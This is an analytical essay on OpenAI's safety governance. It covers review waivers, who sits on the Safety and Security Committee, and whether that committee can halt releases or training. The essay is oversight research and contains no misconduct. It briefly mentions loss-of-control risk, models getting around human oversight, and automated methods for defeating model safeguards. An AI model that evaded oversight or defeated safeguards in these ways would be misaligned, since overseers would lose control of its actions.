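There was a reasonable argument for exempting GPT-4 Turbo from review. It was a variant of GPT-4, which had already been through the joint board's process, and a lawyer could have read the capability threshold as covering GPT-4 but not later versions that were no more dangerous. Every review process needs someone to decide which changes are exempt, or the reviewers will spend their time on bug fixes.

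Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is known to have published a rule on who could waive a DSB review. In the case of GPT-4 Turbo, Altman cited the legal department, which worked for the same management that wanted to launch the product.

Suppose a company plans twenty launches in a year, and its reviewers would hold back four of them if they saw all twenty. The managers may waive five reviews. If they picked the five at random, on average one of the four would escape review, and the reviewers would hold back the other three. But managers have no reason to pick at random, because they know which products have awkward test results and which are due out next week, and waivers are most useful to them for those products. If they correctly guess which four the reviewers would hold back, they can include all four among the five they waive, and the reviewers will approve all fifteen products they see.

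The managers in this example might waive the review in good faith. People who have worked on a product for months often sincerely think that it is safe and that reviewers would raise unfounded objections. The product goes unreviewed whether or not the managers are cynical.

The damage is also hard to see from outside. The reviewers have no file on a product that never reached them, so they cannot tell whether waiving its review was sensible. Anyone who looks at their decisions will find fifteen approvals out of fifteen, and could easily conclude that the year's products were unusually safe.

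Reviewers may also become less demanding over time. If they expect a demanding review to lead managers to waive more reviews, they have a reason to ask for less, so that they at least get to review the next product. Managers can therefore benefit from the power to waive reviews even if they don't use it.

If Murati's account is right, the Turbo case had a further problem, because nobody had granted a waiver. Altman only said that the lawyers had ruled the review unnecessary. Such a claim has the same effect as a real waiver if the person who hears it doesn't check. A fairly simple remedy is to require whoever grants a waiver to put it in writing, with reasons, and send it to the reviewers before the launch. A product without that document would go to review, even if someone reported that the lawyers had said it didn't need one.

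Letting the reviewers decide on waivers would be better still. Managers can fairly object that reviewers are biased too. Reviewers will be blamed for letting a dangerous product through but probably not for delaying a harmless one, so they may grant too few waivers.

A company that doesn't allow waivers can limit the resulting delays by agreeing in advance on kinds of change that never need review, such as bug fixes, and by giving reviewers a deadline for answering requests. Managers would keep most of the convenience of waivers but lose the harmful power to exempt a particular product because they expect its review to be difficult.

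### Who should report an approval

The three enhancements show a similar weakness in how the directors learned of the DSB's decisions. They had to rely on Altman's description, and he also ran the company that wanted to ship the features.

How much directors learn from hearing that a feature has passed depends on how often they would hear the same thing if it hadn't. Suppose a chief executive always reports an approval when there is one, and wrongly reports one in a tenth of the cases where there isn't. He is then ten times as likely to report an approval when the feature has passed as when it hasn't, so his report is useful but imperfect evidence. If he would report an approval in every case, the directors learn nothing from his report. McCauley described a board that was no longer sure where its own chief executive fell between these two cases.

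The DSB was in a better position to report its own decisions because its members knew what they had approved and refused, what was still pending and what conditions they had attached. An executive repeating "approved, provided that the company adds a filter first" in a meeting can easily shorten it to "approved". A short notice from the DSB to the directors after each decision, with every product on its own line, would have given them the correct count.

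Such notices would have left the directors with one less thing to take on trust. Without them, the directors got the right count only because Toner discovered it, and an outside director cannot be expected to do that for every product. The notices would not have improved the reviews themselves, and the directors would still have had to trust the judgement of the DSB, which belonged to the two companies selling the models.

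### NASA's experience with waivers

NASA had a similar problem in its space shuttle programme. The shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board, because a piece of foam from its fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow tanks to shed foam like this, but they had been doing so for years. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank hit a booster. The programme's managers, who were also responsible for keeping it on schedule, chose not to class the event as an "in-flight anomaly", a classification that would normally have obliged them to deal with it before the next flight.

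In its main report, published in August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted more than 3,000 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Over a third had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority as the "sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards". The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

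Engineers paid from a programme's budget depend on the manager whose waiver requests they judge. Giving them the sole right to grant waivers would have achieved little if that manager could cut their posts.

NASA followed the recommendation only in part. Before the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he delegated his power to named senior engineers. In 2006 NASA began exercising this authority through the engineering departments of its field centres instead. Those engineers could still appeal to people outside the programme, but they worked more closely with the programme than the investigators had proposed.

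A dispute in June 2006 showed the limits of this independence. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because of the remaining risk from foam. Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight ended safely.

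Griffin, the head of NASA, could overrule the engineers, but he had to do so openly, with their objections on file, and everyone knew the decision was his. According to Murati, Altman attributed the decision on GPT-4 Turbo to the lawyers, and she had to ask one of them whether that was true.

The comparison with shuttle waivers is imperfect because those were exceptions to a written engineering standard, while AI developers are much less sure what to test for. Toner told the court that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" (Lopatto, 2026). If anything, this uncertainty strengthens the case for an independent waiver authority, because a manager in a hurry can more easily conclude that a rule doesn't apply when it is vague.

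The DSB would not have met the investigators' standard even if it had controlled every waiver. Both companies behind it had products to launch, and neither has published anything to suggest that the DSB's members had separate funding or no responsibility for launch dates.

### Murati's decision to ask anyway

The Turbo case is also some of the best evidence that the DSB had real authority. Altman, who was Murati's boss, had told her that the lawyers saw no need for a review. Few people would have blamed her for taking his word for it. Instead she checked with Kwon, and when his account differed from Altman's, she sent the model to the DSB. She probably wouldn't have gone to that trouble if she had thought of the review as a courtesy.

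Altman reportedly gave Murati a legal reason for skipping the review, which also suggests that he expected her to treat it as compulsory unless someone with the authority to waive it had done so. If people at OpenAI had regarded the DSB as a formality, he could have said that there was no time for it.

Murati treated the DSB's review of GPT-4 Turbo as binding, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have treated a refusal the same way, since the DSB is not reported to have refused the model. It is also unclear how thorough the review was. According to Lopatto, the most Toner would say for the safety board's methods was that they had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The DSB also seems to have had no part in discovering that GPT-4 Turbo was about to miss its review. It got to see the model because Murati doubted what her boss had told her, and she left OpenAI the following year.

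## Who sits on the committee

Neither company has named the DSB's members, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had reasons of their own to favour a launch. OpenAI did name all nine members of the SSC when it formed the committee in May 2024, and the four directors who would make up the rebuilt committee that September.

### The committee of May 2024

Six of the committee's original nine members worked for OpenAI. Besides Altman, they were its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight). Only Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman came from outside the company. TechCentral likewise listed three board members and six employees, and IT Brew made the same point in the headline *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). OpenAI also promised to consult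 outside experts, but the two it named, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, were former cybersecurity officials.

Madry, Weng, Schulman and Knight led the teams responsible for much of what the committee had 90 days to review, so they were partly reviewing their own teams' work. This is tolerable in a body that only gives advice. The people who run a process usually know where it is weak, and three part-time directors would have struggled to write useful recommendations without them.

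This arrangement would have been a poor way to decide whether to release a model, because a head of department who thought a model was unsafe would have had to tell the committee in front of Altman, their boss. If the department head had said nothing, the outside directors could easily have mistaken the silence for agreement.

The timing also made people suspicious because OpenAI had just dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI under human control if it became smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and Leike had accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Morris (2024) suggested in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman's place on the new committee could attract scrutiny after those criticisms.

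### The rebuilding of September 2024

The 90 days ended on 26 August 2024, and OpenAI published the committee's recommendations three weeks later. The first of the five areas they covered was independent governance. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff members had left the committee. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone stayed, as did Kolter, the new chair, who had been a director for 39 days.

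Altman sat on both the committee that recommended this change and the full board that reviewed the recommendation before OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI has not said whether he voted or recused himself in either case.

Altman's departure therefore does not show that the directors overruled him. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, thought the company had probably removed him to answer concerns about conflicts of interest. Altman may have shared those concerns, or he may have seen that opposing the change would look bad. Either way, he kept his seat on the full board, which shares the committee's power to delay a release.

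The new committee was much more independent of management but had less technical knowledge. The May committee had included several people who could have read a safety evaluation and spotted what was missing. After September, Kolter was the only member who did machine learning research.

### Christiano and the current members

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026. He had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. When he joined the SSC, he was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models.

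Christiano wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model. He worried most that AI systems would soon be able to do AI research themselves, so that capabilities would improve very quickly while developers still did not know how to make the systems reliably safe. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside.

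The announcement said that Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. The recusal prevents him from using a public post to help or supervise a company he helps to govern, but it does not restrict what he can do on the SSC.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. But according to the Foundation's announcement, which is the better source, he is only an observer at the for-profit company. He can listen to the Group's directors but has no vote there and no duty to its shareholders.

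Kolter is also a director of the nonprofit but not of the Group. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised California and Delaware that the SSC's chair would stay off the Group's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds the condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, would not serve on the Group's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline.

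It is less clear that the appointment met California's version of the requirement. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI, requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means as of October 2025, one of the existing directors had to give up a seat on the Group's board, and appointing a newcomer would not meet the requirement. California may well accept Christiano, who has never sat on the Group's board and is arguably a better choice for that reason.

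The SSC probably has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI's *Our structure* identifies only Kolter as a member, but it lists D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman among the Foundation's directors, and none of the three is known to have left the committee.

### Four tests of independence

OpenAI calls every Foundation director except Altman "independent". The word can mean that a director has no job in management, has no financial interest in the company, does not owe the seat to the chief executive, or knows enough to disagree with the company's experts. A director can easily be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

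| Member | Joined the board | Management role | Known ties | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | None | Held posts at Bosch and Gray Swan when appointed | Machine learning, including ways to defeat models' safeguards |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | None | Runs Quora, which sells access to AI chatbots | Software and consumer technology |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | None | Not established | Cybersecurity and intelligence |
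| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | None | Sat on three listed companies' boards when appointed | Law and compliance |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | None since 2021 | Former employee; holds no OpenAI equity | AI alignment and model evaluation |

All five pass the management test, which the committee of May 2024 failed. But the memorandum with California does not require OpenAI to keep it that way. It requires a majority of independent directors on the Group's board and only independent directors on the Group's audit, pay and nominating committees. It has no such rule for the SSC, apart from the condition on the chair. The Foundation's board set out the committee's powers in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which may also restrict who can join, but OpenAI has not published it.

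The financial test is harder to apply because OpenAI has disclosed so little. Under the memorandum, an independent director of the Group must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgement. The Group's directors therefore judge each other's independence. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

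Kolter's known ties are modest. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that he was chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. AI developers are likely customers for such a firm, so a contract between Gray Swan and OpenAI would matter, but the announcement did not mention one.

D'Angelo has a more direct commercial interest. When OpenAI rebuilt the committee, his company Quora was selling subscriptions to Poe, an app that gives users access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. If OpenAI delayed a model, Quora could still offer other companies' models, but it depends on OpenAI as a supplier while D'Angelo oversees OpenAI's safety.

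Seligman was a director of Paramount Global, MeiraGTx and Intuitive Machines when she joined OpenAI's board, according to OpenAI (2024). None of these is an AI developer. There is too little evidence to judge whether Nakasone passes this test.

Christiano has been the most forthcoming. In comments on the LessWrong copy of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that he had no OpenAI equity and had held none when he joined the government. He also confirmed signing OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021. Another commenter described the agreement as a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or interfere with its business relationships, but Christiano disagreed with the legal analysis behind that description. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had never enforced the terms against criticism and never would.

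Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition that includes the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that a majority of OpenAI's directors had business entanglements that could affect their judgement. It singled out David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, because OpenAI's website profiles both companies as customers. The OpenAI Foundation had announced the two men as directors of both the nonprofit and the Group.

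The coalition's count of entangled directors is more informative about the board than about the SSC. When the coalition was writing, before Christiano joined, the board had ten directors, and six of them were probably not on the committee. All the entangled directors could have been among those six. The coalition's criticism is a good reason to ask each committee member for disclosures, but it is not evidence that any particular member has a conflict.

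Disclosures by individual members would not reveal the Foundation's own financial interest. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group and will receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. Even a member with no shares sits on the board of a charity that becomes much richer if OpenAI grows fast. The Foundation's stake could also encourage caution, since a serious accident might destroy much of its wealth. But the financial cost of a delay is immediate and fairly certain, while the accident it might prevent is less certain and further off, so the coalition is probably right that the stake favours speed.

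Kolter and Christiano stand out for their technical ability. In 2023 Kolter's team showed that software could automatically find ways around the safeguards of large language models, which is directly relevant to judging whether OpenAI's safeguards will hold. Christiano has evaluated advanced models for the government. Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, is well qualified to judge whether OpenAI can stop someone stealing a model, but that is a different question from whether the model is dangerous.

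The members who know most about AI also tend to have links to the industry, because people gain that knowledge there. A committee of complete outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI's staff to explain the evidence. Including both experts and outsiders is sensible, provided the experts disclose their ties and the outsiders are willing to question them.

### Who chose the members

Directors may be reluctant to challenge a chief executive who helped them onto the board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, devised a simple way to estimate how many directors are in that position. They defined co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office:

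co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

"Co-opted Boards" examines large listed American companies between 1996 and 2010, measuring co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Boards with more co-option were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results, and they paid the chief executive more without tying pay more closely to performance. Their companies also invested more. Formally independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive seemed to monitor poorly. The share of directors who were independent and had arrived before the chief executive was a better guide to a board's monitoring than the usual count of independent directors.

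Of the four members of the SSC in September 2024, D'Angelo joined the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019, and Seligman, Nakasone and Kolter joined after Altman returned in November 2023. Co-option, the share of members who joined the board after the chief executive took office, was therefore 75%, whether Altman's tenure is counted from 2019 or from his return. Christiano's arrival raised it to 80%, assuming the other four are still members.

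Coles, Daniel and Naveen also used a tenure-weighted version, which divides the co-opted directors' combined years of service by the whole board's. The result is very different. In September 2024 Seligman had served about six months, Nakasone three and Kolter one, against more than six years for D'Angelo, so weighted co-option was only about 12%. By September 2026 it had risen to roughly 45%, mostly because the same people had stayed on the board.

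The weighted version assumes that directors gain influence as they serve longer, which is reasonable for many boards. But the SSC's chair was its newest member in 2024, so the 12% is probably too low. The 75% is also sensitive to single appointments, because replacing one person on a committee of four can move it by 25 percentage points, compared with ten points on a board of ten.

Appointment dates are also only a rough guide to who chose whom. OpenAI announced Seligman's appointment on 8 March 2024, in the same post as Altman's return to the board. The existing directors were D'Angelo, Taylor and Larry Summers, so Altman apparently had no formal say in choosing her, though they may well have consulted him as chief executive. He was a director when Nakasone, Kolter and Christiano joined, but he had one vote among several.

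The study's outcomes are also a poor match for the SSC. Its measures of monitoring included whether directors removed a chief executive when the company performed badly. The SSC cannot dismiss Altman, OpenAI had no listed shares in 2024, and a committee might be strict about safety but generous about pay. The study applies better to the full board, which can dismiss him. By September 2026, D'Angelo was the only one of the board's ten directors, apart from Altman himself, who had joined before Altman became chief executive.

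D'Angelo's record does not fit a simple link between co-option and loyalty. He sat on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he kept his seat when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever resigned. The study would predict this of a director who owed the chief executive nothing. But he also stayed to work with Altman, and he has the clearest commercial link to OpenAI's products of any committee member.

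Christiano is a different kind of counterexample. A chief executive looking for a docile overseer would be unlikely to pick someone who had publicly put the chance of catastrophe within three years at 15%. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI gained credibility by appointing a respected critic, whether or not it planned to listen to him. Some LessWrong commenters took this or a similar view. One wrote that links with OpenAI had historically led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". A different commenter defended the appointment and trusted him to resign and explain why if the role proved ineffective.

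### Directors as overseers

Some critics think no choice of directors would be enough. After leaving the board, Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist that even well-intentioned self-regulation would "end up unenforceable" without outside oversight, as TIME reported. They think the profit motive is too strong for a formally independent board to resist, so governments have to regulate AI companies. Their own experience supports this view, because they dismissed Altman but could not enforce the decision.

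Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar point about the 2025 restructuring, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. His claim is about how directors behave, and their board membership alone would not establish it.

D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also serve on the Group's board, so they help to run the business that wants to release a model and then judge, as SSC members, whether it is safe. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. The Group's other shareholders can also remove some of its directors by a two-thirds vote. They cannot remove anyone from the SSC, but a director who values both seats has a reason not to annoy them.

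OpenAI replies that splitting the boards completely would produce "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the Group's meetings learn about products and launch dates early and can raise a safety concern before the company has committed itself. A separate committee might not hear about a model until it was nearly ready.

Under California's memorandum, the nonprofit's directors also have legal duties that an outside critic does not, both to its mission and to the public it is meant to benefit. When the Group's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In theory, then, someone who sits on both boards should make the same decision in either role. Directors who sit on both must take yearly training in these duties, although one of the trainers is the Group's own chief compliance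 officer.

These duties are useful only if someone enforces them. A state attorney general can sue a charity's directors, but courts generally defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, so the duties deter self-dealing better than they correct poor judgement. A committee that read the evidence and approved a dangerous model in good faith would probably be safe from legal action.

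The four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, for cooling-off periods and for publishing results. The assessors employ specialists who can test a model directly, which a part-time director usually cannot do. But they have no vote on the Foundation's board and no say in who runs the company. If they find a serious problem and OpenAI's managers disagree, they need someone like Kolter or Christiano to act on it.

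## What the committee may decide, and where it sits

In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the SSC, "along with the full board", would have the authority to delay a release. In October 2025 it agreed with California that the SSC could halt a release, and the agreement's wording did not mention the full board. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides and the board can reverse him. These differences matter most when the directors disagree.

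### From advice to a power to halt

The board has had the right to overrule management on safety since the first Preparedness Framework of December 2023, before the committee existed. The directors could hold back a model that management had judged safe. Bloomberg Law took this as a sign that OpenAI was giving them more power (*OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, 2023). A right to reverse a decision is weaker than a right to approve it, because the launch goes ahead unless the directors hear about it in time and vote against it.

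The committee of May 2024 could not stop anything itself, because it only made recommendations to the board, as Carrier Management (2024) reported.

The committee, rebuilt in September 2024, was supposed to have more power, but OpenAI described that power ambiguously. It said the committee could delay a release "along with the full board", which could mean that either body may order a delay alone or that they must act together. If they must act together, the committee gained little, since the board could already hold a model back. A delay would last "until safety concerns are addressed", but OpenAI did not specify who would judge that they had been.

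The second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. Staff first write a Capabilities Report on the model's abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. If the model may have crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on the protections they plan. The SAG reads both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk.

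The chief executive has considerable influence over the SAG. He or his designate appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Management can also decide without the SAG taking part because, as OpenAI put it, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". But the SAG has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. This improves on the GPT-4 Turbo episode, in which Altman reportedly cited the lawyers on a similar question.

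After management makes a decision, the SSC can review it and demand reports, but the framework reserves for "the Board" the power to reverse it or order a different course. This is some evidence for the joint reading of the September 2024 wording, in which the committee examines a launch and the board acts.

OpenAI also seems to have changed its mind about who approves the rules. In September 2024 it promised an "integrated safety and security framework" that the SSC would approve. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the SAG makes a recommendation on any change to the framework and the chief executive decides. The two frameworks may be different documents, but OpenAI is not known to have published another that fits the 2024 description.

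OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, gives the SSC an even smaller role. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The legal department manages updates, and important ones "will be presented to" the SSC for oversight. The directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for European purposes. On deployment decisions, the document refers readers to the April 2025 procedure, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

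By November 2026 OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release outside the company. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI did not say who decides at each stage, and its wording does not guarantee the SAG or the SSC a role.

| Text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | What they can stop |
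|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 (Bloomberg Law) | SAG | Management | Board | A release |
| First SSC, May 2024 (Carrier Management) | SSC | Board | Not stated | Nothing on the SSC's own authority |
| Rebuilt SSC, September 2024 (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | SSC "along with the full board" | A release, until concerns are addressed |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 (OpenAI) | SAG | Chief executive or designate | Board; the SSC may review | A release, or development of the most dangerous models |
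| Commitments to the states, October 2025 (California Attorney General; Delaware News) | Not stated | OpenAI Group, subject to the SSC's approval right | SSC | A release; other measures to reduce risk are also possible |
| Risk management post, November 2026 (OpenAI) | SAG, if consulted | Not stated | Not stated; the SSC may oversee | A move to the next stage |

### Whether the committee can act alone

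OpenAI made the commitments of October 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring in court. Each obtained promises about the SSC before agreeing to this.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to order steps that reduce a model's risk, "up to and including" a halt to its release. The committee can therefore impose conditions on a release as well as block it. It could presumably limit a model to a few hundred vetted users or require OpenAI to remove a feature first. At least on the face of the text, it does not need a vote of the full board or management's consent. Delaware's version is almost the same, and Delaware News called the SSC "a critical decision maker".

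The power applies even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so management cannot overcome an objection by showing that the model passed its tests. The clause also limits a Preparedness Framework exception that allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them. To use the exception, OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that it wasn't meaningfully adding to the overall risk. Even then, the SSC could insist on the original safeguards.

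The word "has" in California's text implies that the SSC could already halt a release by itself before the restructuring, presumably under the board's unpublished resolution of 15 September 2024. But the day after that resolution, OpenAI told the public that the committee would exercise its authority along with the full board. Either the resolution gave the committee more power than OpenAI announced, or the memorandum describes a shared power as the committee's own. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, which would probably show which is true.

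The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right can be much stronger than a power to halt, because if the committee does nothing, a model that needs its approval can't be released, while a model it only has the power to halt can be.

It is unclear which actions need the SSC's approval. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain read the terms broadly, as approval rights over "safety and security decisions", which would include individual launches. A narrower reading fits the text better. The approval right covers safety and security "as described above", and just above that the memorandum describes oversight of "processes and practices". The separate power to halt launches would also be nearly redundant if every launch needed the SSC's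 approval, though this isn't conclusive because lawyers sometimes write overlapping protections on purpose. The right also has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has never described that practice.

Even the narrow version would be worth having. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was revising the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The framework leaves such changes to the chief executive. If the contract covers safety processes, he would need the SSC's approval too, which would prevent management from weakening the rules and then complying with the weaker version. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, read the deal similarly, telling KPBS that it gave the committee a "pretty active role", with control over safety procedures as well as the right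 to halt a release.

The SSC has probably been able to halt a release on its own since at least October 2025. The memorandum is more recent than the framework, OpenAI signed it with a state that can sue, and its wording on this point is much clearer. OpenAI more likely neglected to update the framework than meant to deny the committee this power. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the framework didn't mention the restructuring.

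### Training and internal use

A power to halt releases would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. Whether the SSC can intervene before release therefore matters as much as whether it can act alone.

The committee's oversight certainly extends to training, since the memorandum covers "model development and deployment". That is broader than the remit of the DSB, a joint board that by OpenAI's account had no say in what the company trained. But a release is the only thing the memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt. OpenAI could argue that "up to and including" makes halting a release the most drastic measure available, and that stopping a training run goes further. The committee could reply that oversight of development would mean little without the power to order a pause, and that a pause is an obvious way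 to mitigate a risk that arises in training. The committee's argument seems better, but a court could reasonably accept either.

The Preparedness Framework has firmer rules on development, though they do not give the SSC the decision. It classes a dangerous capability as High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High cyber capabilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a Critical model, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

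OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI had promised in the framework to make an update before any model reached that level. It had not done so, although it did list protections for Astra, such as isolated testing and restricted network access. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising.

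Whether OpenAI could continue developing Astra depended on whether a list of protections for one model counts as specifying a standard. The framework gives that judgement to the chief executive, and the board can reverse it. The SSC could have reviewed his decision, but the published rules did not require him to get its agreement first unless its contractual approval right applies.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is weaker on internal use because it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's November 2026 procedure is better here because it requires a review before employees start using a model for practical work. If the SSC oversees that review, it can object well before release.

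The SSC's oversight also has a gap after OpenAI has passed a model to Microsoft. It covers the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is not one of them. According to Nolan, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology covers key technical details of production models, though not the weights of models that count as research. The committee might be able to stop OpenAI from handing over a new model. But if Microsoft already had the model and tested it on Bing users in India, the SSC could not order it to stop. The DSB was designed for this case, and there is no sign that the SSC has taken over that part of its job.

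### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them

California can sue OpenAI over the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum's only parties are the state and the nonprofit, so an employee, a user or an outvoted member of the SSC probably could not sue under it. They would have to persuade the Attorney General to act. California also consented to the restructuring on the condition that what OpenAI had told it was accurate, so it may have a further argument if the SSC turns out to have less power than OpenAI claimed.

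Delaware's Attorney General has a separate basis for acting. Under state law she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Both states depend on learning that something has gone wrong. The memorandum entitles California to meet members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior managers of the Group every quarter. It does not provide for meetings with the SSC, so California could go a long time without hearing from the directors who are meant to use the power.

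The Transparency in Frontier AI Act offers another way to enforce some of these rules, because a company that breaks its own published safety framework can face penalties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the penalties could reach millions of dollars. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law required little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about following it.

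The law is less useful for protecting the SSC. The framework that OpenAI now publishes to comply with the law does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It refers instead to the April 2025 procedure, under which the board reverses decisions. The state could therefore argue that OpenAI had broken its published framework if management defied the board, but the memorandum would be the stronger ground for a case if management defied only the SSC.

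The committee's powers are easier to change than the enforcement clauses suggest. California and OpenAI can end the memorandum only by mutual consent, but the memorandum lets the SSC's powers change while it remains in force. The nonprofit must give the state advance notice of "material changes to the SSC's authority", but there is no minimum notice period and the state has no veto. The state might therefore get only a day's notice before the directors weaken the SSC. Some other changes require at least 21 days' notice, including a change of control of the Group or a move of either headquarters out of California.

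OpenAI could hardly abolish the power to halt releases this way, because it has promised that the SSC "will continue to have" it. The directors could more plausibly make a smaller change, such as requiring four votes out of five for a halt or letting the full board lift a halt after a week. OpenAI could describe either as a change to how the committee uses its authority, and California would have to decide quickly whether to object.

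The contract containing the approval right is even less protected. OpenAI has to send material amendments to the state "promptly", which could mean after they take effect. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force.

A stock market listing would probably make more of this public. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and it would normally have to tell investors in a prospectus that a nonprofit committee can stop it from selling its main product. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC would keep its rights after the listing.

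### Between the Foundation and the company

The people who build a model report up through the management of OpenAI Group to the Group's board. The SSC reports to the Foundation's board, which has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them. The Foundation gets this control from a special class of shares, since its 26% economic stake would not be enough. Bartlett called it unusual for a minority owner to have such oversight.

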